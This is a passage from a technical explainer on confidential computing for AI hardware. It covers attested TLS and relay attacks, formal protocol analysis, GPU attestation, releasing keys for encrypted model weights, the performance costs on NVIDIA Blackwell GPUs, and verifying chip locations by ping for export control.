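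### Tying the evidence to the connection

Even after a verifier completes all seven steps, a laboratory can still send a secret to the wrong computer through an attack called relay. Suppose the laboratory's key service tries to open an encrypted connection to one of its nodes, but an attacker's computer answers. The attacker passes the nonce to a genuine node and sends back that node's evidence. Every signature and measurement is correct, so the service releases the model's key over its connection to the attacker's computer.

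*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of this problem and proposed binding the evidence to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The node creates a TLS key pair inside the TEE and includes a hash of the public key in its evidence. In the notation of the first section, the signature becomes

σ = Sign(*sk*; *n*, H(*pk*), *m₁*, …, *mₖ*),

where *pk* is the TLS public key. CENSUS built its test in a similar way. The server put the nonce and a hash of its certificate into a 64-byte field of the Intel quote, and the client then checked that the server used the same certificate when they connected. An attacker can forward this evidence, but can't complete the connection without the private half of the TLS key.

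The protection therefore depends on the TLS key staying secret. A stronger method ties the evidence to one connection. When a TLS connection opens, the client and server exchange public values *gˣ* and *gʸ*, from which both can compute a shared secret, *gˣʸ*. They use it to derive keys for the rest of the handshake, the opening exchange in which the server proves its identity. They then derive fresh keys for the data. If the node's evidence includes a value computed from the data keys, it matches only that connection. A relaying attacker has separate connections to the client and the genuine node, and their keys differ, so the node's evidence doesn't match the client's connection.

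| What the evidence contains | What an attacker needs for a relay |
| --- | --- |
| A nonce | Control of the connection |
| A nonce and the node's TLS public key | Control of the connection and the TLS private key |
| A nonce and a value from this connection's data keys | A forged quote, or a TEE that the policy accepts and the attacker can read |

The last row shows a limit that no binding method removes. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, set out two combinations that are each enough for an attacker to read a client's request while the genuine service goes on answering:

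*T* and *R*, or *T* and *B*.

*T* is the ability to pass as the service, for example with its certificate key. *R* is the use of a live TEE that satisfies the client's policy, in a way that exposes the request. *B* is a copy of the attested secret that an attacker can use on an ordinary computer. In designs where one TLS key identifies the service and also appears in the evidence, anyone who steals that key has both *T* and *B*.

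Their own system, TLSLatch, binds the evidence to the server's fresh key for each connection and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. On a server with Hygon processors, it completed one-kilobyte requests in 57% to 66% less time than a design that wraps one encrypted connection inside another, so binding evidence to each connection doesn't have to be slow. This binding makes *B* hard to get, but only the policy can restrict *R*, for example by accepting only the laboratory's own nodes.

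### What formal analysis has proved

Researchers test such designs with programs like ProVerif and Tamarin. The analyst describes the protocol and a security goal, and the program looks for a sequence of messages that violates the goal or a proof that none exists. As *Misbinding Raw Public Keys to Identities in TLS* (2024) explains, the attacker in these models controls the network and can read, change and insert messages, while signatures and encryption always work as intended. The method finds mistakes in a protocol's logic, but not a weak cipher or a tapped memory bus unless the analyst includes one in the model.

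In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed Intel's version of RA-TLS and a design proposed at the IETF. Both send evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker could divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. One compromised TEE could then endanger every connection that uses the protocol. The client needs to check the service's identity as well as the evidence.

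In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways to bind evidence during the handshake, using a model in which designers had already prevented diversion. The methods used nonces, the server's public key, a value computed from the client's opening message, and combinations of these. Using ProVerif, the researchers found that all seven allow relay. In *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, Sardar (2026) attributes this to the node binding its evidence to the connection before the server has proved its identity. At best, these designs tie the evidence to the handshake keys, but a model's decryption key would be encrypted with the data keys. Sardar lists no known attacks on designs that send evidence after the handshake, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exist.

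The researchers named four affected implementations: Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI; Meta's Private Processing; Edgeless Systems' Contrast; and a shared industry prototype. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the proof that none of the four achieved even the weakest of the model's three levels of binding. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design extensively, but without formal methods. By September 2026 the maintainers of the prototype had archived it, and another company, Privasys, had moved to attestation after the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

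How serious a relay attack is depends on whether the attacker needs a private key. An attacker can relay evidence that contains only a nonce without stealing anything, but if the evidence also contains the TLS public key, as in Cocos AI, the attacker needs the matching private key. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), which covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, includes this condition and lists no known exploitation. An attacker may be able to get the key without fully compromising the TEE, because a small software bug may leak a key without exposing anything else, and some operators create the key outside the TEE and load it later. Keys can also be guessable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors returned insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, and evidence can't show whether a node made its TLS key from good random numbers.

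Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues also compare severity scores. The Cocos AI flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 in the public catalogue, BreakFAST scored at most 5.9, and TEE.fail has no entry. They conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores support this only weakly, since TEE.fail lets an attacker forge evidence outright but has no score because the vendors exclude physical attacks. The formal proofs are a better reason to change the protocol.

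A successful proof covers only the parts of a system that it models, and it depends on the model's assumptions. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) used Tamarin to verify that the attestation protocol of its system, Hacher, keeps secrets and returns authentic results, even with an unlimited number of simultaneous sessions. The model assumes perfect cryptography and a secure channel for one of the first key exchanges, and it treats outside components as black boxes. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024) covers attestation, key derivation and the movement of running virtual machines between servers. It leaves out memory encryption, which TEE.fail attacked, and the table that keeps the hypervisor out of protected memory, which Fabricked attacked. The analysis found attacks on the interface, but the researchers could not run them on hardware because open-source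 tools did not yet fully support moving SEV-SNP machines.

The scope of a formal model can also change the result. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, Sardar added the initialisation phase to a model of Intel TDX and found that integrity, freshness and secrecy all failed for the trusted computing base that Intel claimed. Earlier models, which covered only the attestation protocol, had not revealed these failures.

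### GPU evidence from another computer

The link between CPU and GPU evidence has a similar weakness. A GPU signs a nonce and its measurements, but its report doesn't identify the CPU or the virtual machine that asked for it. In an honest node, software inside the confidential virtual machine provides the link. NVIDIA's driver opens an encrypted session with the GPU and requests the report, and the verifier trusts that software because the CPU's evidence covers it. In CENSUS's test, the server chose the GPU's nonce, so the client depended on the CPU's evidence to know that the GPU's evidence was fresh.

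Chuang and colleagues exploited this dependence in TEE.fail by using forged CPU evidence to support GPU evidence from a different computer. They tested the attack on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. Two applications built on dstack, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's check while running with no TEE protection. The verifier accepted the GPU evidence because it was genuine and its signatures were valid. A customer would have seen a full pass and sent data to a machine whose operator could read everything.

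Even when a verifier requests CPU and GPU evidence together, two valid responses can still come from different buildings. Intel's composite check puts both results into one token, but its software collects the evidence separately, and according to the documentation, trust in the GPU relies on the CPU's TEE.

One remedy is for an organisation to sign a certificate for the permanent identifier of each of its CPUs, as Sakurai (2026) proposes in *TEE Anchor*. The verifier performs the usual checks and then confirms that the identifier in the evidence matches one of these certificates. An attacker who extracts a key from their own server can't pass it off as one from the organisation's servers, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to its chip. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, while TEE Anchor also covers AMD's and Arm's.

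TEE Anchor covers only CPUs, so a laboratory would have to add the identifiers of the eight GPUs that belong with each pair of CPUs. Even then, an attacker could relay evidence from a listed node, so the laboratory also needs to bind the evidence to the connection.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) tests directly whether two TEEs share a machine. TEEs on the same computer derive the same machine-specific key from their shared processor, and one uses it to encrypt the verifier's nonce. If the other can't decrypt the nonce correctly, the evidence came from a different machine. An Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU have no factory secret in common, so for now the verifier has to rely on the enrolment record to show that they are in the same machine.

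### Who runs the verifier

The relying party can leave the checking to a chipmaker or a cloud company, or do it itself.

| Verifier | Whose judgement the relying party accepts | What each check needs | Works without internet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service | NVIDIA's, for the GPU only | NVIDIA's service | No |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel's and NVIDIA's | Both companies' services | No |
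| Intel Trust Authority with a local GPU verifier | Intel's | Intel's service, and NVIDIA's for reference values and revocation | No |
| Google Cloud Attestation | Google's | Google's service | No |
| The relying party's own | Its own | The makers' certificates, reference values and revocation data | Yes, with older revocation data |

A relying party that runs its own verifier can write its own rules and no longer has to trust another company's verdict. It still needs the chipmakers' certificates and reference values, and it still has to trust Intel not to misuse the processor keys that Intel can derive.

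An independent verifier matters most when the alternative belongs to the cloud company that the customer wants to check. Google Cloud suggests its own verification service only "if your trust model allows it". The service checks a quote from a software TPM that Google manages, so Google supplies the component that signs the evidence and also judges the result. A customer who wants protection from Google should request the report signed by the AMD or Intel processor and check it with a verifier that Google doesn't run.

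Schambach and colleagues' EnclaveX lets customers avoid trusting the host with the verifier. It runs the verification service inside a TEE, and the customer attests that service before giving it a policy. The host can then run the verifier but can't alter its rules unless the TEE is compromised.

Outside services also fail. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token, and Intel advises customers to build in retries. Customers who don't supply an NVIDIA access key get no guarantee of availability and may have their requests throttled. When CENSUS ran its tests in April 2025, compatibility problems kept Intel's composite check from working on Google Cloud, so the team checked the CPU and GPU separately and linked the results by hand. Intel's local GPU verifier removes one call to NVIDIA but still has to fetch reference values and certificate status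 from NVIDIA.

Speed is a weaker reason to choose one option over another. Sakurai's measurements imply that conventional verification took about 14 milliseconds with a local tool and about 122 milliseconds through Microsoft's Azure service. The two tests used different machines and Intel TEEs, so the comparison is rough. At those rates, checking the CPUs of all 1,250 servers one after another would take about 18 seconds locally and two and a half minutes through Azure.

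If a laboratory keeps its most sensitive cluster off the internet, its verifier can store the makers' root certificates, Intel's version tables and revocation lists, and NVIDIA's reference values. Some of these go out of date. In Intel's sample result, the certificates behind NVIDIA's reference values expire in late 2027. The result also records that NVIDIA's revocation response contained the right nonce, and a verifier that requires a matching nonce can't use a stored response. If staff bring in new files once a week, the cluster may accept a stolen key for up to a week after the maker revokes it. The laboratory can compensate by keeping its own list of approved machines, from which it can remove a suspect machine without waiting for the chipmaker.

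A government checking exported chips can run its own verifier too, but the owner controls the chips' internet connection. When a cluster stops responding, the government can't tell an outage from a refusal by the owner. It has to set a deadline after which a missing response counts as a failed check, or send an inspector who can deliver the nonce and collect the evidence on site.

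## Turning a passed check into access to models and jobs

A result token has no effect until a service rejects requests from nodes that lack one. The most useful thing for a laboratory to withhold is a model's decryption key. If the laboratory stores its weights only in encrypted form, a server that fails attestation can copy the files but can't read them.

### Releasing the key to the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for this, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a version for Kubernetes clusters. Put together, they work like this:

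1. The laboratory encrypts the weights with a data key *K*. It then encrypts *K* with a second key, which stays inside its key service.
2. It writes a release policy and registers the reference values for the approved hardware, firmware and software.
3. The scheduler picks a suitable node, which starts a confidential virtual machine containing a loader program.
4. The loader creates a key pair for this one request, gets a nonce, and has the node include the new public key in its evidence.
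5. The key service has the evidence checked and compares the result with the policy.
6. It decrypts *K*, encrypts it again with the loader's public key, and sends it back.
7. The loader recovers *K*, decrypts the weights inside protected memory, and starts taking requests.

In the earlier notation, with *pk′* as the loader's public key, the evidence is σ = Sign(*sk*; *n*, *pk′*, *m₁*, …, *mₖ*) and the reply is Enc(*pk′*; *K*). An attacker who relays a genuine node's evidence therefore receives *K* encrypted so that only the genuine node can decrypt it. This does not protect against forged evidence, because someone with a stolen attestation key can sign evidence that contains their own public key.

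Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the loader to be generic and to contain no secrets, since the host can read and reverse-engineer its image. One approved loader can then serve many models, so reviewers only have to examine one program. But the loader's hash then doesn't identify which model a node should get, so the policy has to tie each key to particular nodes or jobs. Otherwise, a node admitted to serve a small model could request the key to the best one.

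The design also lets a model owner send weights to hardware that it doesn't own. NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use its confidential computing to protect proprietary models on customers' premises. These customers have physical access to the servers, so the model owner relies on them not to attempt the memory attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

### Who can change the release policy

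Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud company's service, under the laboratory's account. However, an attacker who takes over the account's administrator login can find the encrypted weights, edit the key service's policy and decrypt the weights without attacking a chip.

The laboratory can instead run the key service on its own machine, but building the service securely and checking evidence correctly are both hard. Or it can run the service inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the RAND Corporation's report on securing model weights as effectively requiring the TEE option for its two highest security levels, which cover attackers up to the most capable states. Some confidential virtual machines have no permanent storage for the key, so the service may have to run continuously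 and hold the key in memory.

Someone administers the key service in all three cases, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that its design does not stop. A laboratory could require two people to approve every policy change. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. A server that crashes overnight may then have to wait until someone reconnects the key service.

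The large clouds offer different release conditions:

| Cloud | What a condition can test | What the customer has to get right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Azure | Claims in Microsoft's attestation token, such as the type of TEE or who signed the program | Choosing claims that identify the software |
| Amazon Web Services | The hash of the image running in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's own kind of TEE | Updating the hash with each release |
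| Google Cloud | Claims in Google's token, including the container image in its Confidential Space service | Writing a policy that compares them |

Azure's flexibility makes it easy to write a key-release policy that checks too little. A sample policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires an SEV-SNP virtual machine that Azure considers compliant, which anyone can rent. The caller's account also needs permission to release the key, so a stranger's machine couldn't get it, but the policy accepts any software that runs under an authorized account. Amazon's condition is stricter about software, though Amazon supplies the hardware, the attestation evidence and the key service.

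Developers have also complained that none of the three lets a key policy test NVIDIA's GPU tokens directly. A laboratory that wants the GPUs checked before a key is released has to put another service in between. NVIDIA's design uses Trustee, an open-source package whose key broker, according to NVIDIA, coordinates the attestation and releases keys only when the policy allows it. Using it makes the broker part of the trusted computing base.

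### Giving each program an identity

Besides the model, a node may run programs that collect logs or monitor temperatures, and these shouldn't be able to request the weights. Workload identity separates them from the model by giving each running program its own short-lived credential.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for such credentials, and SPIRE is open-source software that issues them. A program's name consists of the organisation's domain and a path such as "inference/model-a". SPIRE attests the node first and then the program:

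1. An agent on the node proves the node's identity to a central SPIRE server.
2. A program on the node asks the agent for a credential.
3. The agent asks the operating system and Kubernetes about the caller, for example which user account and container image it runs under.
4. If the answers match an entry that an administrator registered earlier, the program gets a certificate or token with its name and an expiry time.
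5. The agent renews a certificate before it expires, as long as the entry remains.

Other services can then accept "inference/model-a" without knowing which server it runs on. A thief who copies the credential can use it only until it expires, often within an hour.

SPIRE's "node attestation" covers methods of very different strength. The agent can use a key in a TPM, a statement signed by the cloud provider, or a one-time token that an administrator pasted in. The token proves nothing about firmware, and a TPM key only identifies the machine unless the server also checks the TPM's measurements. A laboratory would have to require a full hardware check at the first step, because a compromised operating system could otherwise give the agent false information at the third.

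Schambach and colleagues close this gap in EnclaveX by moving the check on the application into the confidential virtual machine. A kernel module, which the machine's measurement covers, hashes the application and signs the result. EnclaveX also turns off memory dumps, so that an administrator who opens a command line in the machine can't simply copy the application's memory. On an H200, these additions had no measurable overhead beyond that of the confidential virtual machine and GPU.

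### The scheduler, the network and storage

The strongest way to refuse a node is for the key service to withhold the key, because without it the node can't read the model, whatever its administrator does. The other controls stop different things.

| Where | What it withholds | What it stops | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key service | Decryption key | An unapproved node reading the weights | A node that already has the key |
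| Job scheduler | Jobs | Sensitive jobs landing on unsuitable nodes by mistake | An administrator who relabels a node |
| Network | Connections | Unapproved machines joining the cluster, and bulk copying out of it | Small leaks over permitted connections |
| Storage | Files and disk keys | A node reading data before it passes | Data already in memory |
| Service endpoint | Answers to requests | Callers without permission | Someone with a stolen login |

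In NVIDIA's Kubernetes design, the scheduler looks for a label that marks a node's GPUs as being in confidential mode. This avoids wasting time starting jobs that the key service would refuse, but it doesn't stop a dishonest operator, because the label is the operator's own claim and isn't signed by a chip.

Network rules are harder to tamper with if a separate processor enforces them. Lambda, a cloud company, configures the BlueField cards in its rented servers so that the server's own operating system can't access them. An intruder who controls the operating system therefore can't rewrite the rules the card enforces, although the customer has to trust Lambda to set them.

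Such rules can also slow the theft of model weights, which are far larger than the text a model produces. In one of the tests described below, eight GPUs produced about 5,700 tokens (word fragments) per second, or roughly 23 kilobytes of text per second. If the network limited a server's outgoing traffic to five times that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 100 days. The limit would do little to protect the decryption key, because a typical key is 32 bytes long and would fit in a single reply.

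Pattern Labs and Anthropic would allow the encrypted files to sit in storage with weaker security, since nobody can read them without the key. This is sound as long as the key stays secret, but a thief who obtained the key would then need only the files, and that is a reason to guard them too. Attestation can also protect stored data. Microsoft says that when an Azure confidential virtual machine starts, it must pass attestation before it receives the keys that unlock its disk.

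Whoever runs the cluster controls most of these points, so a government checking exported chips would have to require the owner to use those points and then find out whether the owner did.

### When good servers fail the check

Suppose that each of the 1,250 servers in the running example wrongly fails a check 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them pass is

0.999¹²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.29.

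A training job that needs every server would fail to start about seven times in ten. Allowing the job to run with slightly fewer servers would make this much less likely.

| Servers the job can do without | Chance that it can start |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 29% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 5 | 99.8% |

Retrying also helps. If a second attempt is also independent, a good server fails both only once in a million checks, and all 1,250 pass 99.9% of the time. Retrying weakens security little, because altered firmware will give the wrong hash again. But many real faults aren't independent. The GPU mismatch that Google Cloud warns about lasts until someone fully restarts the virtual machine, and a missing reference value after an update makes every updated server fail at once.

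Each re-check of a running job is another chance for a false failure. If the laboratory checks every hour and stops the job at the first failure, the job will last about 1.4 hours on average. With one retry, a 30-day job will still have about 0.9 false stops on average, and with two retries about 0.001. If a stop loses half an hour of work, it wastes 5,000 GPU-hours.

The policy therefore has to specify what happens to a running job, which should depend on why the check failed. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* calls for attestation denials to carry a reason code, which makes this possible. If the verifier didn't respond, the node can reasonably continue until its credential expires. If the firmware has a newly published flaw, the laboratory might let the job reach its next checkpoint (a saved copy of its progress) and then replace the node. If a measurement changed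 without an approved update or repair, the laboratory should disconnect the node immediately and restart the job from a checkpoint saved before the node's last good check, because the node may have corrupted the training after that check.

### How long an admission should last

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. It therefore doesn't delay individual requests. But if the chipmaker revokes a node's key after the node has been admitted, the node keeps its access unless something triggers another check.

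Short-lived credentials force that check. Let *T* be a credential's lifetime, and suppose that each node renews halfway through. Let *D* be the longest verifier outage that the cluster has to survive, and *E* the longest that the laboratory will let a node keep its access after it stops qualifying. A node always has at least *T*/2 left when an outage begins, and it can hold a credential for up to *T* after its last good check. So the laboratory needs

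2*D* ≤ *T* ≤ *E*.

Credentials must last at least eight hours to survive a four-hour outage. The 1,250 servers would then make 7,500 checks a day, or about five a minute, which is a light load. If eight hours of exposure is too long, the laboratory needs a backup verifier or a way to cancel credentials early. Program credentials can expire sooner than node credentials if the service that issues them runs inside the cluster and doesn't depend on an outside verifier.

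Checking more often has limited value. A repeat check can detect that the node has restarted with different firmware, or that a key or version is no longer acceptable, but it can't detect a change made in memory. Restarting the node from approved software removes such a change, unless the intruder has also altered something that survives a restart. Reloading the model afterwards takes little time. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential mode (their tests are described below), moving a one-terabyte model from the CPUs to eight GPUs would take 13 to 36 seconds, plus the time to fetch and decrypt the files.

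### From eight GPUs to a rack

Confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs now covers a whole eight-GPU server. NVIDIA lists multi-GPU support for the H100, H200 and B200 in the release notes for its Kubernetes design, and its performance article adds the B300, the GPU in the running example.

The release notes require every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode. A virtual machine that uses several GPUs must take all of them, so a customer who needs two connected GPUs has to rent all eight. The supported CPUs include AMD's Milan, whose root seed Shen and Qin extracted using software alone. A laboratory therefore can't rely on NVIDIA's support alone when deciding whether to release weights to a particular combination of chips.

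The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area from one server to a whole rack. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch — again* lists 11 cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. NVIDIA says the rack performs nearly as well as unencrypted systems, but its product page gives no figures. With the larger protected area, one faulty part can take 72 GPUs out of use, compared with eight today, if the operator admits or refuses each rack as a whole.

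### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

Four companies published measurements for Blackwell GPUs in 2026, and all four sell confidential computing products or services. Their results range from almost no loss to more than double the delay. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed but lost 13–27% of its throughput when serving language models. They attribute this loss to the connection between the CPU and the GPU.

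Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured that connection. The CPU directs the GPU by sending it commands, and in confidential mode each command took about 12 microseconds longer because it had to cross an encrypted channel. One model needed about 185 commands for each round of tokens:

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms.

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds on a round that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands on the GPU and replaying it with one command. In a synthetic test, this method reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

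A second delay occurs when the GPU returns each token. Serving software normally prepares the next round while the token is on its way back, but in confidential mode it has to wait. Patches for SGLang, a widely used serving program, move the waiting to a separate thread. On a single GPU, the patches and recorded commands together reduced the loss from as much as 39% to under 1%, although the two figures come from different models.

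Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, also found that the slowdown depended on the software. Confidential computing increased the delay between tokens by about 1% with a serving program that NVIDIA had adapted, and by over 100% with an unadapted program handling few requests at a time.

| Measured by | GPUs | Workload | Cost |
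| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Serving Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Serving MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | About 3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same, with 256 tokens out | 14.4% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Serving Qwen3-8B, unpatched SGLang | 34–39% less throughput |
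| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training a 41-billion-weight model in 16-bit arithmetic | Steps 13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same model in 8-bit arithmetic | Steps 24% longer |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B | 21.0% less throughput |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on the same model | 29.7% less throughput |

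NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance. In its own table, only two of the 14 configurations lost 2% or less, and the average loss was just under 4%. That is still a small loss when serving a valuable model. NVIDIA's promise that customers need no code changes is more misleading, because unpatched software can lose a third of its throughput.

Confidential mode slows training more than serving because the GPUs exchange far more data during training. If the losses for the 16-bit model and for full fine-tuning applied to all 10,000 GPUs in the running example, the laboratory would lose the output of roughly 1,200 to 2,100 of them. The real loss could be larger, because both training tests used only one server. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data between servers has to pass through the CPUs and their slow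 encrypted channel. A new standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area, once hardware and drivers support it. Until then, a laboratory might use confidential mode for serving and rely on attested firmware, locked racks and network rules for its largest training runs.

### After the key service has released a key

A laboratory can't recall a key after releasing it. When a credential expires, the node can't fetch another model, but it may still have the old key and a readable copy of the weights. Encrypting the stored files again with a new key doesn't protect that copy.

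The laboratory can limit in advance what each key release exposes. If it encrypts each model version with a separate key, an old key can't decrypt the next version. It could also split a model between two servers and encrypt the halves with different keys, so that an attacker who compromises one server gets only half. The servers would then have to exchange data for every token, over the connection that confidential mode slows down most.

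The approved program can also misuse the key or let someone else misuse it. NVIDIA's threat model does not cover vulnerable serving code, a malicious image from the model provider, or applications that write users' data to their own logs.

Finally, attestation identifies the node and the program but not the person sending the request. Someone with a stolen password or a former employee's login can use the model through a node that passes every check. NVIDIA leaves it to the application's developer and the organisation that owns the data to decide who may use the model. Confidential computing can make such misuse harder to notice. If users encrypt their prompts so that only the TEE can read them, the laboratory's staff can't check them for suspicious requests. Any misuse filter then has to run inside the TEE, as part of the software that the verifier approves.

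## Establishing where a node is

A server with approved firmware and an enrolled key produces the same attestation evidence in a guarded data hall in Singapore as in a warehouse in Shanghai. The owner's enrolment record may include a location, but it is accurate only if nobody has moved the server since.

Location matters to a laboratory or a cloud customer because servers can be physically attacked. Intel and AMD rely on the building's security to prevent live attacks on server memory, but Rezabek and colleagues point out that the processors' reports contain no evidence that the building is guarded. For a government, a chip's location can determine whether its owner is breaking the law. The Commerce Department rule that Johnson describes treats data centres differently depending on their country, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a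 data centre. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

### Distance from delay

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, picks a nonce, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
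2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, after time *t*, and checks the signature.

The signal had to go out and back within *t*, so the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t*/2,

where *v* is the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled. Light covers 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, which gives 150 km for each millisecond of round trip. In glass fibre it travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives 100 km.

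If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 500 km away by fibre, or 750 km away if its owner has built a perfectly straight radio link. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre and 25 at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip therefore can't be in Shanghai, or even in Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is about 2,000 km from Singapore.

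| Fastest reply to Singapore | Limit in fibre | Limit in a vacuum | Cities within the vacuum limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Singapore, Johor Bahru |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Also Kuala Lumpur |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Also Bangkok, Jakarta, Hong Kong |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Also Shanghai, Beijing, Tokyo |

The 5-millisecond reply could also have come from Kuala Lumpur, so it doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore. More landmarks narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them, but the result is still rough. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. This is often enough to rule out a country, but not to confirm that a chip is in the one data centre named on a licence.

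Congestion, winding cables or an owner holding back the reply can all make a chip look farther away than it is. A slow reply therefore doesn't show that a chip is in China, though a fast one rules that out. The rule has to require the owner to produce a fast reply by some deadline. Because delays only add time, the landmark can send a hundred pings and keep the fastest, so a busy network will cause few false alarms.

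To make the chip look nearer, the owner would have to send a signature before the nonce arrived, which is impossible as long as the landmark picks the nonce and uses its own clock. But someone who has physically stolen a chip's key can put it on a small computer in Singapore, which then signs in place of a GPU in Shanghai. The attacks of 2025 took keys from CPUs, so a landmark locating a GPU should require a signature from the GPU itself. A TPM would be a poor choice because on some servers it is on a plug-in board, which an owner could leave in Singapore while shipping the rest. GPU fingerprints might eventually help to expose a copied key.

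### Signing time, private cables and silent chips

The measured round-trip time also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If a GPU takes 20 milliseconds to sign, a measurement from a landmark in the next room shows only that the GPU is within 2,000 km by fibre. Subtracting the 20 milliseconds would let an owner who found a way to sign in 5 milliseconds hide up to 1,500 km of distance. The most that can safely be subtracted is the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature. Faster signing may therefore improve the check more than extra landmarks would.

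Some methods use typical internet delays instead of the physical limit, because real routes are slower than a straight cable. Suppose ordinary traffic covers 60 km for each millisecond of round trip. A reply after 20 milliseconds then suggests that the chip is 1,200 km away, but it could be 2,000 km away on a direct private cable. IAPS warns about owners who use dark fibre, spare cable that they can reserve for their own traffic. Treating delays as distances also lets an owner shift the estimated location by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. If the verifier uses each delay only to set a maximum distance, based on the physical limit, neither trick can exclude the chip's true location, but the possible area is larger.

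Landmarks also have to be close to the chips, particularly near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond over fibre to a server in the same city in under 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was not across the border. If signing takes longer than that, the government has to use another method.

Pings also cannot locate a chip that is not connected. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that delay-based checks offer little visibility during shipping and warehousing, before anyone installs the chips. A smuggler can also avoid failing a ping by never connecting a GPU to a landmark. The government therefore needs a register of exported chips, so that it can notice which ones have not been pinged and ask about them.

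Some silent chips will have broken. If one GPU in twenty fails each year, as in the enrolment example, the owner of 10,000 GPUs can plausibly report 500 broken ones annually. A dishonest owner could sell working GPUs and report them as broken. To catch this, the government would have to inspect the broken hardware, or at least a random sample of it.

IAPS thinks a software-only system for locating nodes would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. GPUs that can sign attestation reports already have the key that such a system needs.

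### Pings and inspections

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced the most detailed comparison of methods. Feldgoise said in an interview with Tavenner that they reviewed five types: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, pings, and inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to. An effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

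The researchers concluded that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. The other methods are not secure enough, and some are also not accurate or verifiable enough. Satellite positioning, for example, can be accurate to a few metres but relies on the chip to report its own position. IAPS estimates that faking GPS signals can cost as little as about $200, and the real signals may not reach the inside of a data centre.

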